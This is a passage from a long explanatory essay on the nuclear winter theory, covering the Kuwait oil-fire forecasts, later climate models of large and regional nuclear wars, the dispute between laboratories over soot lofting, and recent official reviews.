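| Sagan | Some in the stratosphere | Crop failures in South Asia, perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere |
| Crutzen | – | 5–10 °C of cooling beneath the cloud after 100 days |
| Turco | Upper troposphere | Up to 3 °C of average cooling in the Middle East, and a thin layer over the hemisphere |
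| Small | Mostly about 3 km | Less smoke than Turco expected |
| Singer | About 1 km | Smoke gone in three to five days |
| British Meteorological Office, Livermore | – | Local cooling, little change elsewhere |
| **What happened** | Mostly about 3 km, at times 6 km | Strong local cooling; the monsoon did not fail |

The stratosphere over Kuwait begins at about 13 kilometres or higher, so even the highest smoke rose less than halfway to it. The smoke did cool the area beneath it. According to Discover, temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 11 °C below normal, and Bahrain, 240 kilometres away, had its coldest May on record. Sagan later acknowledged in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* that his forecast had been wrong.

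*Discover* wrote that "in one way or another, everyone was wrong", but the same article described the British and German teams' forecast of local cooling and an intact monsoon as close to what happened.

### Why the forecasts failed

Researchers who studied the plumes found several surprises, nearly all of which reduced the smoke's effect on climate. One surprise was that the fires gave off so little soot. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke estimated about 3,400 tonnes a day, or roughly 0.1 million tonnes a month. That is about a thirtieth of Turco's figure of three million tonnes, though the two are not strictly comparable because his figure was for all black smoke reaching the upper atmosphere.

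Five million barrels of crude weigh about 700,000 tonnes, so the 3,400 tonnes of soot amounted to about 0.5% of the oil's weight. The National Research Council had assumed in 1984 that 4% of the fuel burnt in cities would become smoke. Soot makes up at least half the smoke from an oil fire, so the same assumption would have given at least 2% soot, four times what Hobbs and Radke found.

The smoke was also paler than forecasters had expected. Discover reported that the soot was on the whole about half as dark as scientists had assumed. Some wells gave off white smoke, possibly because it contained salt or water vapour. Paler smoke absorbs less sunlight, so it rises less. The particles also mixed readily with water, although forecasters had expected oily smoke to repel it. Randy Cofer of NASA explained that a particle can be 99% one compound and still behave in water like the other 1%, if that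 1% is on the surface. Rain and cloud therefore probably removed the smoke faster than anyone had expected.

In their 1990 review, TTAPS had lowered their estimate of how much smoke early rain would remove, which strengthened their case. This last finding from Kuwait was evidence against that change, at least for oil smoke.

Firefighters also put out the fires sooner than expected. By some early estimates, the fires would have burned for three years and kept replacing the smoke that rain removed.

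### Were the fires a fair test?

The Kuwait fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, mainly because they produced too little smoke. Discover put the amount at less than 1% of that from a full-scale war, and Turco said afterwards that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant". The fires also released their smoke over many months, whereas a war would release it within days. If they produced a million tonnes over eight months, as one later estimate suggests, and the smoke stayed in the air for about a week, only some 30,000 tonnes were in the air at any one time. The smallest cloud in the Los Alamos simulations held 5 million tonnes, more than 150 times as much, and even that was too thin to lift itself above the rain.

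Even a modest amount of smoke can lift itself if it starts high enough, as the Australian wildfire smoke of 2020 did from 14 kilometres. But Kuwait's hundreds of separate fires were scattered over a wide area and never merged into a single column strong enough to carry smoke above the clouds. The burning oil wells therefore could not show whether burning cities would form such columns, which is one of the main questions about nuclear winter.

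The fires did test some of the calculation's inputs, such as how much soot burning oil gives off and how well that soot takes up water. The results counted only partly against the severe estimates. Oil leaving a pressurised well sprays into the air and burns fairly cleanly. Only about a tenth of the plumes were pure black, and those came from pools of spilled oil. A bombed refinery or tank farm would probably burn more like the pools than the wells.

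Another reason not to treat the outcome of the Kuwait oil fires as a refutation is that MacCracken had used the same physics to predict severe cooling from the smoke of a nuclear war and very little from the oil fires. Anyone who counts Sagan's failed forecast against that physics must also count MacCracken's successful one in its favour. The errors in Kuwait were in guesses about how much smoke would rise and how high. Guesses of this kind had always been the weakest part of the theory, however, and Turco had made these with scaled-down versions of his nuclear winter methods. According to Discover, several researchers concluded that the figures for smoke production and self-lofting would need revising but that the basic theory would not change.

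The long-term effects of the fires may never be known, because Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines that June and an El Niño followed. Thomas Sullivan of Livermore found hints that the smoke had affected rainfall in the opposite way to Sagan's forecast. In his simulation, the smoke drifted over parts of India that had heavy rain. He raised the possibility, only as something to investigate, that it had made clouds drop their water early, leaving less for drier regions farther north.

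Few viewers of *Nightline* would have followed any of this. They had seen Sagan, the best-known advocate of the nuclear winter theory, predict a climatic disaster from smoke, and within months they could see that it had not happened. Turco blamed television, where he said "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is left with one prediction. That explains some of the damage, but Singer had no more time than Sagan and his forecast was more accurate.

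### Later versions of the "debunked" reading

People who thought the theory was dead often cited the Kuwait fires. In an article for the Independent Institute, Singer wrote that the fires made a lot of smoke "but it rained out after a few days". He called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science" and argued that water vapour from nuclear explosions would form high clouds and at first cause a "nuclear summer". He did not mention the 1990 revision, though an admission by TTAPS themselves would have helped his case. He had been much more cautious in 1983, when Lepore quotes him as writing that Sagan's scenario "may well be correct" but was too uncertain to be of much use.

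A reader commenting on *Ho Hum Nuclear Winter*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued that cities had burned in firestorms during the Second World War without causing a nuclear winter, and that Crutzen's forecast about the oil fires in Kuwait had failed too. On firestorms, the commenter ignored scale. Researchers usually put the area burned at Hiroshima at about 13 square kilometres. In its 1984 case, the National Research Council assumed that 250,000 square kilometres of city would burn, some 19,000 times as much. Even if that figure was several times too high, the burning of one city is weak evidence about the climate after hundreds burn.

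Russell Seitz still treated the theory as discredited in 2016. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* he called the episode a "scientific fiasco" and compared it to the energy crisis that turned into an oil glut. He credited nuclear winter with drawing attention to how particles change the Earth's heat balance, but said that it had exaggerated the effect "by several orders of magnitude or more". That means at least a hundredfold, whereas the milder models of the 1980s found a third to a half of the cooling in the TTAPS baseline.

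In *Nuclear War and Nuclear Winter*, an episode of the podcast *Skeptoid*, Dunning (2011) said that laypeople who hear about the criticism often wrongly think nuclear winter is "some kind of discredited myth". Yet according to the summary at the top of the episode's page, smoke from a nuclear war "would not result in devastating global cooling". Dunning ended with the remark about "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" that is usually credited to Freeman Dyson, though Dyson told Martin that he did not believe he had said it.

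Dunning's reassurance was based partly on a faulty comparison between smoke and volcanic particles. He multiplied 50 weapons by a million tons of smoke each, divided by the 17 million tons of particles from Pinatubo, and concluded that a regional war would be like three such eruptions. But soot absorbs sunlight, while volcanic particles mostly scatter it, so a ton of soot darkens the surface far more than a ton of volcanic particles.

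### Why interest faded

People could lose interest in the theory without believing it was wrong. Scouras, Ice and Proper considered four explanations for the loss of interest within government: the Cold War had ended, nobody agreed on what to do about nuclear winter, the science remained uncertain, and the subject had been political from the start. They judged the end of the Cold War to be the main cause. As a large war came to seem very unlikely, governments moved their research money to problems they considered more pressing.

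Their own count of publications shows that the end of the Cold War can explain only part of the decline. The number of scientific and policy papers peaked soon after 1983 and was down to one or two a year by 1987. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Most of the decline therefore came before the Cold War ended, and before the *New York Times* article and the Kuwait fires. The count covers only a selection of the literature, so the exact numbers matter less than the order of events. The end of the Cold War explains why interest did not recover after the 1990 review, and why significant papers had essentially stopped by 1994.

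This explanation also fits the 1990s better than later decades. Scouras and colleagues found it increasingly doubtful as India, Pakistan and North Korea built up their arsenals and relations between the great powers worsened. The end of the Cold War made nuclear war less likely without making the smoke from one less dangerous. According to Lepore, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 warheads in 1985, and the United States and Russia still had nearly 15,000 in 2017. Alan Robock, who had worked on nuclear winter since 1984, considered the belief that arms cuts had solved the problem one of the public's main misconceptions.

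The other three explanations don't account for when interest fell, because they describe conditions that already existed in 1984, when interest was near its height. The science was at least as uncertain then. Politics had been part of the subject since Sagan's first article, and at first it brought attention. Martin noted in 1988 that political interests seemed to have influenced how much scientists studied the question. These conditions made the subject easy to drop, but something else had to change before people did so.

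By 1987 the predictions had become milder, which made them less newsworthy, and relations between Washington and Moscow had improved. The novelty had also worn off. Singer cited the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1972 that public attention to an issue tends to rise suddenly and then fade. Nuclear winter fits that pattern fairly well.

Uncertainty did matter in a more practical way. The most effective ways to prevent a nuclear winter were very deep cuts in the arsenals or an end to targeting cities, and many officials thought these impractical or dangerous. Scouras and colleagues observed that it was convenient for these officials to question the science instead. To do so, the officials only had to point to disagreement among the models, not show that the science was wrong.

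People who took the revision as a refutation could draw on material from organised opponents of nuclear winter. Lepore writes that three physicists, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to counter Sagan and defend President Reagan's missile shield. The institute pressed television stations to balance programmes critical of the shield, and it helped to fund the 1986 essay in which Frederick's cousin Russell Seitz declared nuclear winter dead. *Smithsonian* magazine quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who argue that supporters of the shield attacked first Sagan and then science in general.

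These dates fit the decline better than the end of the Cold War does. But the milder results came from Thompson and Schneider, who had helped to build the original case, not from the campaign. Kerry Emanuel and George Rathjens, who made some of the harshest criticisms, were not defending the missile shield. The institute could draw more attention to the scientific revision, which would have happened without it.

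Sagan's prominence made the theory easier to attack, because critics could criticise him personally, and people who disliked him had a reason to welcome any sign that he had been wrong. He told a congressional hearing that he would give the Pentagon's 1985 report a D, or perhaps a C-minus. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, replied that he would give Sagan an F. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley found Sagan so arrogant that he "might have been confused with, well, me". *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (Badash, 2009), the main book-length history, treats research, popularisation and Reagan-era politics as shaping opinion together, and Sagan's exchange with Perle shows how hard they were to separate.

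Even sympathetic writers have continued to repeat an exaggerated version of the claim. Lepore writes that TTAPS forecast a winter that might end "all life on the planet". TTAPS made no such forecast, but any later estimate looks like a drastic retreat when compared with it.

Weart suggests a simpler reason why the finding had so little effect on policy, one that applies whether or not the theory was right. Most people already thought nuclear war too horrible to consider, so learning of another horror did not change their view, and those who believed that a nuclear war could be won scoffed at the science.

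### What the public knew and believed

There is little evidence about public opinion. Scouras and colleagues deliberately left out newspaper articles and the general public's response, so their explanations concern governments and researchers. Von Hippel was a well-placed observer, but his remark that people came away reassured was an impression, and he cited no survey.

In early 2023, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, commissioned a poll of 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States about how much they knew about nuclear winter and where they had heard of it. ScienceAlert reported that only 3.2% of the British respondents and 7.5% of the Americans chose current media and culture as a source. Respondents could choose several sources, so these figures do not measure everyone who had heard of the idea. CSER's *Public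 Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) found that people remembered the debates of the 1980s better than they knew anything more recent.

That pattern suggests that many people stopped hearing about nuclear winter, and that those who remembered it kept whatever view they had formed decades earlier. The poll measured awareness, not belief, so it does not show how many thought science had refuted the idea. But CSER's *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' is too low given current risks* (2023) reported that even brief exposure to recent findings made respondents more doubtful about nuclear retaliation. This counts against Weart's suggestion that the nuclear winter finding had little to add, because hearing about the climatic effects should have made little difference to respondents who had already taken them into account.

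## What has research since 2007 found?

Climate modellers did little work on nuclear winter between Ghan's 1991 paper and 2007, when two studies revived the subject. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, simulated a war between the United States and Russia. A larger team that included all three simulated a much smaller war between India and Pakistan. Stenchikov had worked on the Soviet simulation of 1983, and the larger team also included Toon and Turco, who had worked on the American TTAPS study.

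In the newer models, a given amount of high-altitude soot does more harm than in the 1980s models, mainly because the cold lasts much longer. Researchers still dispute whether a war would put that much soot so high.

### Large wars in modern models

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov took their amounts of smoke from earlier work so that others could compare the results. They used 150 Tg for a war that set off every nuclear weapon in the world, about 5,000 Mt in total, and 50 Tg for a war that set off a third of them. In the simulations, they added the smoke to the upper troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May. NASA's ModelE, which they used, joined an atmosphere 80 kilometres deep to an ocean with currents and sea ice. They ran each case for ten years. No earlier three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter had covered more than about a year and a half.

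With 150 Tg of smoke, the average temperature of the whole planet fell by 7 to 8 °C and stayed there for years. By the authors' comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than normal at the depth of the last ice age. After ten years it was still 4 °C too cold. Summers cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and by more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. Nights in Iowa stayed below freezing for more than a year, and in Ukraine for more than two. Rain and snow fell by 45% worldwide because a cold surface evaporates less water, and the summer monsoons collapsed. (These are global averages over land and sea, so they are not comparable with the 10 to 20 °C in the 1990 review, which described northern land in midsummer.)

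The 50 Tg war produced a third as much smoke as the larger war but had about half the effect, because the larger war's additional smoke had little sunlight left to block. Robock and colleagues called the smaller war's effects severe and unprecedented, but wrote that temperatures did not fall low enough to count as a nuclear "winter".

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case with a finer model. It had 66 layers instead of 23, grid boxes about half as wide and a top at 140 kilometres. Its soot particles could stick together and grow, while those in ModelE kept a fixed size. In the simulation, global cooling peaked at about 9 °C, and for three years the ground received less than 40% of its normal sunlight. The frost-free season shrank to less than 50 days across much of the American interior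 and less than 25 days everywhere in Russia. In Iowa only one night in two years stayed above freezing. The Asian summer monsoon did not return for at least seven years.

The table compares these runs with the India–Pakistan war. The smoke's lifetime is the time until 37% of it remains.

| | India–Pakistan (2007) | A third of all arsenals (2007) | United States–Russia (2007) | United States–Russia (2019) |
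|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or soot (Tg) | 5 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Light each gram absorbs (m²) | 6.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Global cooling | 1.25 °C | A little under half the 150 Tg case | 7–8 °C for years | Peak near 9 °C |
| Loss of rain and snow | 9% | About 22% | 45% | Up to 58% |
| Lifetime of the smoke (years) | 6 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The two 150 Tg runs gave similar results, but they simulated different clouds. The 2007 run used a mixture of soot, paler smoke and dust, with properties based on the TTAPS baseline of 1983. The 2019 run used pure soot, which absorbs 2.7 times as much light per gram. Less sunlight reached the ground in the newer model for eight years, yet for the first 18 months its temperature was almost the same as in the older one. Coupe and colleagues concluded that the newer model's surface temperature responds less to a given loss of sunlight. The runs therefore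 agree partly because these two differences offset each other. Their agreement is still useful evidence, since both models put the northern farmland below freezing in summer, but it does not establish the amount of cooling to within a degree or two.

The war assumed to produce 150 Tg of soot also changed. In the 2007 study, it used the whole world's arsenal of 5,000 Mt. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues used an estimate by Toon and others that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, all aimed at urban areas, would produce 180 Tg, which they rounded down. Those warheads total 440 Mt, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. Aiming smaller warheads at cities explains part of the difference, but the climate results are only loosely tied to any particular war if the same amount of soot can come from two wars that differ elevenfold in explosive power. Coupe and colleagues called their case "a near worst case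 scenario".

### Why the smoke stays up for years

In the 1983 paper, rain cleared most of the smoke within weeks. By 1990 TTAPS expected a remnant to last about a year. Newer studies find lifetimes of 3.5 to 6 years, mostly because their models extend high enough for the smoke to keep rising. The three-dimensional models of the 1980s ended at the top of the troposphere, or at 20 to 32 kilometres, and many runs lasted only 20 to 40 days. In the 2019 simulation, sunlight lifted some of the soot to about 80 kilometres.

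The soot stays high in the atmosphere because no rain falls there and its small particles sink slowly. In the 2007 model, soot particles had a radius of 0.1 micrometres, compared with 0.5 for the sulphate droplets that volcanoes produce. Unlike soot, these droplets also absorb little sunlight, so they stay just above the troposphere and last about a year.

The war would also slow the circulation that normally clears particles from the stratosphere. Air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics and sinks near the poles over several years, carrying particles down with it. Because the surface would be colder, less air would rise in the tropics. Coupe and colleagues found that this upward motion fell by more than 80% for up to four years.

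Smaller soot clouds last longer because sunlight reaches nearly every particle in a thin cloud. In a very thick cloud, the upper soot shades the soot beneath it, so the lower part absorbs less sunlight and rises less.

Soot particles that collide and stick together fall faster, which is the main reason the soot's lifetime dropped from 4.6 years in the older large-war study to 3.5 years in the newer one. After ten years, 19 Tg of soot was still in the air in the older run and less than 2 Tg in the newer one. In the newer run, sunlight was back to normal after about ten years, but the surface stayed 0.5 to 1 °C colder than normal for up to 15 years because the ocean had lost so much heat and the sea ice had spread.

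Both studies assumed that the soot started in the upper troposphere, and all of these results depend on that assumption. In ModelE, rain also could not remove soot during the first 24 hours. Robock and colleagues thought their starting height might be too low, since satellites and aircraft had found smoke from forest fires in the stratosphere. They said their greatest uncertainty was the total amount of smoke.

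### A hundred small bombs

The study that drew the most attention was *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007). It concerned a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. The total of 1.5 Mt was less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals at the time. Robock and colleagues assumed that the fires would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere.

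The planet cooled by about 1.25 °C for several years and was still 0.5 °C colder than normal after ten years. Global rainfall dropped by 9%. This cooling could ruin harvests in places where crops already grow near their limits, though it is not a nuclear winter and the authors did not call it one. Coupe and colleagues cite a farming study in which a regional war cut Chinese maize and rice production by 15% for five years.

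Five teragrams of soot spread over the whole planet makes a thin cloud, with about 0.01 grams above each square metre. At an absorption cross-section of 6.2 square metres per gram, it removes about 6% of overhead sunlight. Its effect depends on how long it lasts. In the Los Alamos runs of the 1980s, a 5 Tg cloud that started below 9 kilometres was almost gone after 40 days. The 2007 team released its soot higher up, at about 30 degrees north in strong May sunlight, and the soot lasted six years. These results show how much a small war's effects depend on the height at which the soot starts.

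In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues ran the same 5 Tg case in the model that Coupe later used for a large war. The soot lasted even longer, 8.7 years, and ozone over populated areas fell by 20 to 50%. Mills said in a UCAR press release, *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*, that the effects of a given number of weapons looked more severe as the picture became more detailed. That was true of the work up to then, but the soot particles in his simulation could not grow, and in Coupe's large-war simulation particle growth shortened the soot's life.

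Researchers have also assumed a larger war. Robock's web page *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, which lists his group's work, includes a 2019 study of an India–Pakistan war that produces 27 Tg of soot, more than five times the original amount.

### The dispute over the fires

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubted that the soot would get so high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled the same hundred bombs, but first simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of its smoke, and then ran a climate model. When they placed 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, at about 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same climate effects as Robock's team. But their simulated fires left nearly all of the soot below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. The resulting temperature changes were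 small, concentrated in the high Arctic and distinguishable from ordinary variation for no more than five years, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter.

So the two groups agree about the climate but not about the fire. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the Los Alamos study with that of Mills and colleagues and also traces their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

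The Los Alamos team had modelled a fire in a suburb of Atlanta that included a country club. In a published comment in 2019, Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that it was the wrong kind of place and the wrong kind of fire. They estimated that the target area itself held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) answers four objections:

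- **Too little fuel.** The Los Alamos team ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads and considered the point resolved.
- **Too much wind.** The wind at the surface was 2.4 metres per second, which they said was low enough for a firestorm.
- **No moisture.** Their air was dry, so the plume gained no heat from condensing water. They agreed that this needed more research.
- **Too short a run.** They had simulated only 40 minutes of the fire, but argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would leave the fire in that time.

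They also agreed that their original fire had not become a firestorm. They thought a firestorm was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the contents of a concrete building can burn even if its walls do not.

The missing moisture is a more serious weakness. In an ordinary thunderstorm, heat from condensing water supplies most of the lift that carries air to great heights. A 2022 study of plume simulations concluded that researchers should not use dry runs to judge how high a firestorm would send its smoke. A dry model also leaves out the rain that would remove some of the soot.

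### What Livermore found

A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020), came closest to testing both positions. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, which, like Los Alamos, designs American nuclear weapons. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, they simulated plumes in moist air and varied the fuel.

| | Robock and colleagues (2007) | Reisner and colleagues (2018) | Wagman and colleagues (2020), little fuel | Wagman and colleagues (2020), much fuel |
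|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Not simulated | About 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Air around the fire | Not simulated | Dry | Moist | Moist |
| Where the soot goes | Upper troposphere, by assumption | Mostly below 12 km | Lower and middle troposphere | Stratosphere |
| Effect on global climate | 1.25 °C of cooling | Small, for up to 5 years | None on average | Cooling; sunlight reduced for about 4 years |

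With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot rained out and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms and a hundred simultaneous fires like the firestorms of the Second World War, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science, a popular science site, put the cooling at 1 to 1.5 °C, about the same as in the 2007 study. But sunlight recovered after about four years, while earlier studies had found effects lasting 8 to 15 years.

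The quantity of fuel determines both how much soot a fire makes and how high the heat carries it. If each of a hundred bombs burned 13 square kilometres, the area usually given for Hiroshima, fires with 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre would consume 208 Tg. Producing 5 Tg of soot would then require a yield of 2.4%, which is plausible. At 10 kilograms per square metre, the fires would consume 13 Tg of fuel, and the same yield would produce only 0.3 Tg of soot. The Los Alamos team reported 3.7 Tg because it counted all the burnt fuel as soot, which it described as an upper bound. This assumption favoured the other side's case by increasing the quantity of soot, but the team still found little effect because the soot stayed at low altitude.

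Neither fuel figure describes a typical city. The higher is close to that of Hamburg in 1943, and the lower is below even the American average that Bush and colleagues found. The rough threshold for a firestorm, 40 kilograms, lies between them. Some districts in South Asia probably exceed it and others do not, so the result of a real war would depend on how many of each the bombs hit. The Livermore team called it a worst case to assume that all hundred bombs would start fires like Hiroshima's rather than smaller ones like Nagasaki's.

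On this evidence, Robock's team was wrong to assume that a hundred bombs would put 5 Tg of soot at high altitude, because that would require all hundred to start firestorms. Reisner's team was equally wrong to call significant cooling "highly unlikely" based on one simulated fire with little fuel and dry air.

Both sides have relevant interests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, helped pay for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies. Robock's group has received money from the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks and supports a $4 million programme on nuclear winter. The 2007 and 2019 papers on large wars both end with a call for disarmament. Funding does not seem to have determined the results, though, since one weapons laboratory found conditions in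 which the soot reaches the stratosphere and the other did not.

### One group and its critics

Most of the climate simulations since 2007 come from one group of collaborators around Robock, Toon and Bardeen. Coupe and colleagues wrote that the 2007 and 2019 runs were "the only two comprehensive climate model simulations" of the 150 Tg war. Robock is an author of both, and both begin with the same mass of soot, at the same height, over the same two countries and in the same week of May. A second model can expose errors in how the first handles winds, oceans and radiation, but not errors in the starting conditions they share. Members of the group also wrote many of the later papers on crops, fisheries, ozone and the ocean, so an error in the soot would affect those papers too.

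In 2026 Harrison, Robock and others published a paper to make the output of their climate and impact models easier for other researchers to use. Outsiders can now examine the results more easily, although independent simulations would be a stronger check.

In a 2016 study of a regional war, Pausata and others simulated soot mixed with organic material and found that the particles grew and fell out of the atmosphere sooner. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, a December 2025 paper by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. The team simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot, near the low end of estimates for a full-scale war, released over the United States and Russia in the first week of January.

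More than two thirds of the soot stayed low and disappeared within a year. Only 2.0 Tg of the 12 Tg rose above about 15 kilometres, where soot lasts for years, compared with 5.2 Tg of the 24 Tg. Doubling the release therefore increased the long-lived soot 2.6 times. At least in this range, a thicker cloud heats the air more, which lifts a larger share of the soot.

In the Canadian team's simulations, the world cooled by an average of 0.17 °C with 12 Tg of soot and 0.62 °C with 24 Tg from the sixth year to the fifteenth. In the 2007 study of India and Pakistan, 5 Tg was still cooling the planet by 0.5 °C after ten years. Several differences between the studies could explain why the Canadian team found less cooling for a given amount of soot. The team released its soot in winter, when there is little sunlight to lift it, and assumed that the soot took up water from the start, so rain removed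 it easily. Their model also had a lower top and represented the stratosphere more coarsely. It became unstable above about 40 Tg, so the team could not use it to simulate the 150 Tg war.

Unexpectedly, the simulated 12 Tg war made the planet about 0.36 °C warmer than normal in the first summer. Soot heated the air above, which sent more infrared down to the ground. The warm air also suppressed the rising currents and evaporation that normally cool the surface. These effects outweighed the loss of sunlight for a few months, though rainfall still dropped. The result is from one model, and Cheung and colleagues asked others to try to reproduce it. S. Fred Singer had argued in the 1980s that smoke might warm the ground, and the simulation produced a version of this effect for a small cloud and a short time, before a long cooling.

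### What this means for the claims of 1983 and 1990

| Claim | Year | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough smoke would bring freezing temperatures to continents in summer | 1983; in 1990 only for some regions | Supported by both 150 Tg runs |
| The cold would last months, or one to three years | 1983; 1990 | Too short: it lasts about a decade with 150 Tg |
| Monsoons would fail | 1990 | Supported by both 150 Tg runs |
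| Soot would destroy much of the ozone layer | 1990 | Supported, even for 5 Tg if it reaches the stratosphere |
| An attack of 100 Mt on cities could freeze the land for months | 1983 | Not supported |
| A full-scale war would produce enough soot | Both | Not settled |

The India–Pakistan studies revive the idea that a small war could harm the whole world, but they do not vindicate the TTAPS scenario of a 100 Mt attack. TTAPS estimated in 1983 that a thousand warheads of 100 kilotons would produce about 135 Tg of smoke. Toon later estimated 180 Tg from 4,400 such warheads, or 0.041 Tg each, which gives 41 Tg for a thousand. That is less than a third of the 1983 figure and below the 50 Tg whose effects Robock and colleagues thought too mild to call a winter. The first thousand warheads would probably hit the densest districts, so the figure on Toon's assumptions would be somewhat higher than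 41 Tg.

The newer research doesn't support Sagan's threshold either. At 0.041 Tg of smoke per warhead, about 2,400 warheads would be needed to produce his 100 Tg, which is above his range of 500 to 2,000. More importantly, the newer model runs show no sharp boundary. Damage begins with a few teragrams of smoke in the stratosphere and grows more slowly as more is added.

The newer work strengthens the original warning about famine. Robock and colleagues noted that the SCOPE reviewers of the 1980s had assumed one year without harvests and concluded that most people would starve. In the 150 Tg runs, farming in the northern middle latitudes would fail for several years in a row. None of these climate models predicts whether anyone would survive, so they provide no direct evidence about the claim that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

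### The National Academies report

The most thorough official review since the 1980s is the National Academies report of 25 June 2025, which Congress requested in 2021 and the NNSA contracted the National Academies to produce. The committee first examined computer models of smoke sources, for which it had access to classified information, and then reviewed the open literature on everything from the explosions to the effects on society. It ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate the temperature change or other climate effects of particular wars.

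The committee proposed four wars for future modellers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Its predecessor's study in the mid-1980s had assumed 25,100 weapons and up to 8,500 Mt. The largest of the new wars has fewer than half the warheads in the 2019 simulation, and the committee wanted a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. It also judged that countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. These choices would tend to reduce the smoke. According to *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the Academies wanted researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the whole "realm of possible outcomes".

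The committee accepted the basic chain of events. Smoke high in the atmosphere would quickly cool the land, disturb rainfall within 10 to 14 days, damage the ozone layer and leave the ocean cold, possibly for decades after the smoke had gone. In the worst cases, the light available to marine plants could drop by up to half. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond.

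Its list of gaps overlaps closely with the dispute between the laboratories:

- Nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities hold or what it consists of. Old fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.
- Researchers do not know how rubble burns, how several nearby explosions would interact, or how much firefighters could do.
- Existing models often cannot predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise, and many studies simply assume a height.
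- The ratio of black soot to paler organic smoke is highly uncertain, though it affects how much light the smoke absorbs, how far it rises and how long it stays.
- Predictions for the ocean rely on a single Earth system model, and mostly on cases with a great deal of soot.

The committee mainly recommended organised comparisons in which several research groups give their models the same inputs and study the differences, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Researchers would start with war scenarios and fires, then feed a range of results into climate models and finally into models of crops and society. This would directly address the reliance on one group. The committee called the number and extent of its recommendations "daunting" but did not rank them, so the agencies that might fund the work have little guidance on where to start. The Livermore results suggest starting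 with the fuel in cities, because it determines whether there is any global effect to model.

### The United Nations panel

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War and asked it to report in 2027. Its subject is broader than climate and includes fallout, which the American committee left out.

Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published on 3 November, is meant to help such findings reach policymakers. Pugwash is an international organisation of scientists that has worked on nuclear disarmament since the 1950s. The collection grew out of a workshop in Stockholm on 12 June 2026, where natural scientists, political scientists, lawyers and officials discussed the effects of nuclear weapons, particularly for the Nordic countries. Pugwash, its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS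 University of London organised the workshop.

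## What does the episode show about reporting uncertain catastrophic risks?

Participants and historians disagree about who was responsible for the public's confusion over nuclear winter. Some blame scientists for overselling a first estimate, and others blame critics who had a political interest in spreading doubt. The social scientist Brian Martin thought politics had shaped both the models and the attacks on them, while Scouras, Ice and Proper argue that the field lost its credibility because of scientists' advocacy. The evidence for overselling is strong, but that does not mean the scientists should have kept quiet.

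### Did scientists oversell a first estimate?

The claims became more extreme the further they got from the climate model. TTAPS used a baseline war of 5,000 Mt and explained that the oceans would moderate the cold. Ehrlich and colleagues, writing about the biological effects, chose the "severe" war of 10,000 Mt as their reference case because of its implications for policy. Martin points out that they also applied temperatures calculated for land to the whole globe. Sagan then told a mass audience that human extinction was a real possibility. The scientists stated caveats, but each step started from the severe end of the range.

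As a precaution, Sagan and his colleagues agreed to hold the Washington conference only if the paper first passed review at a workshop and prominent biologists examined it, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book on the subject.

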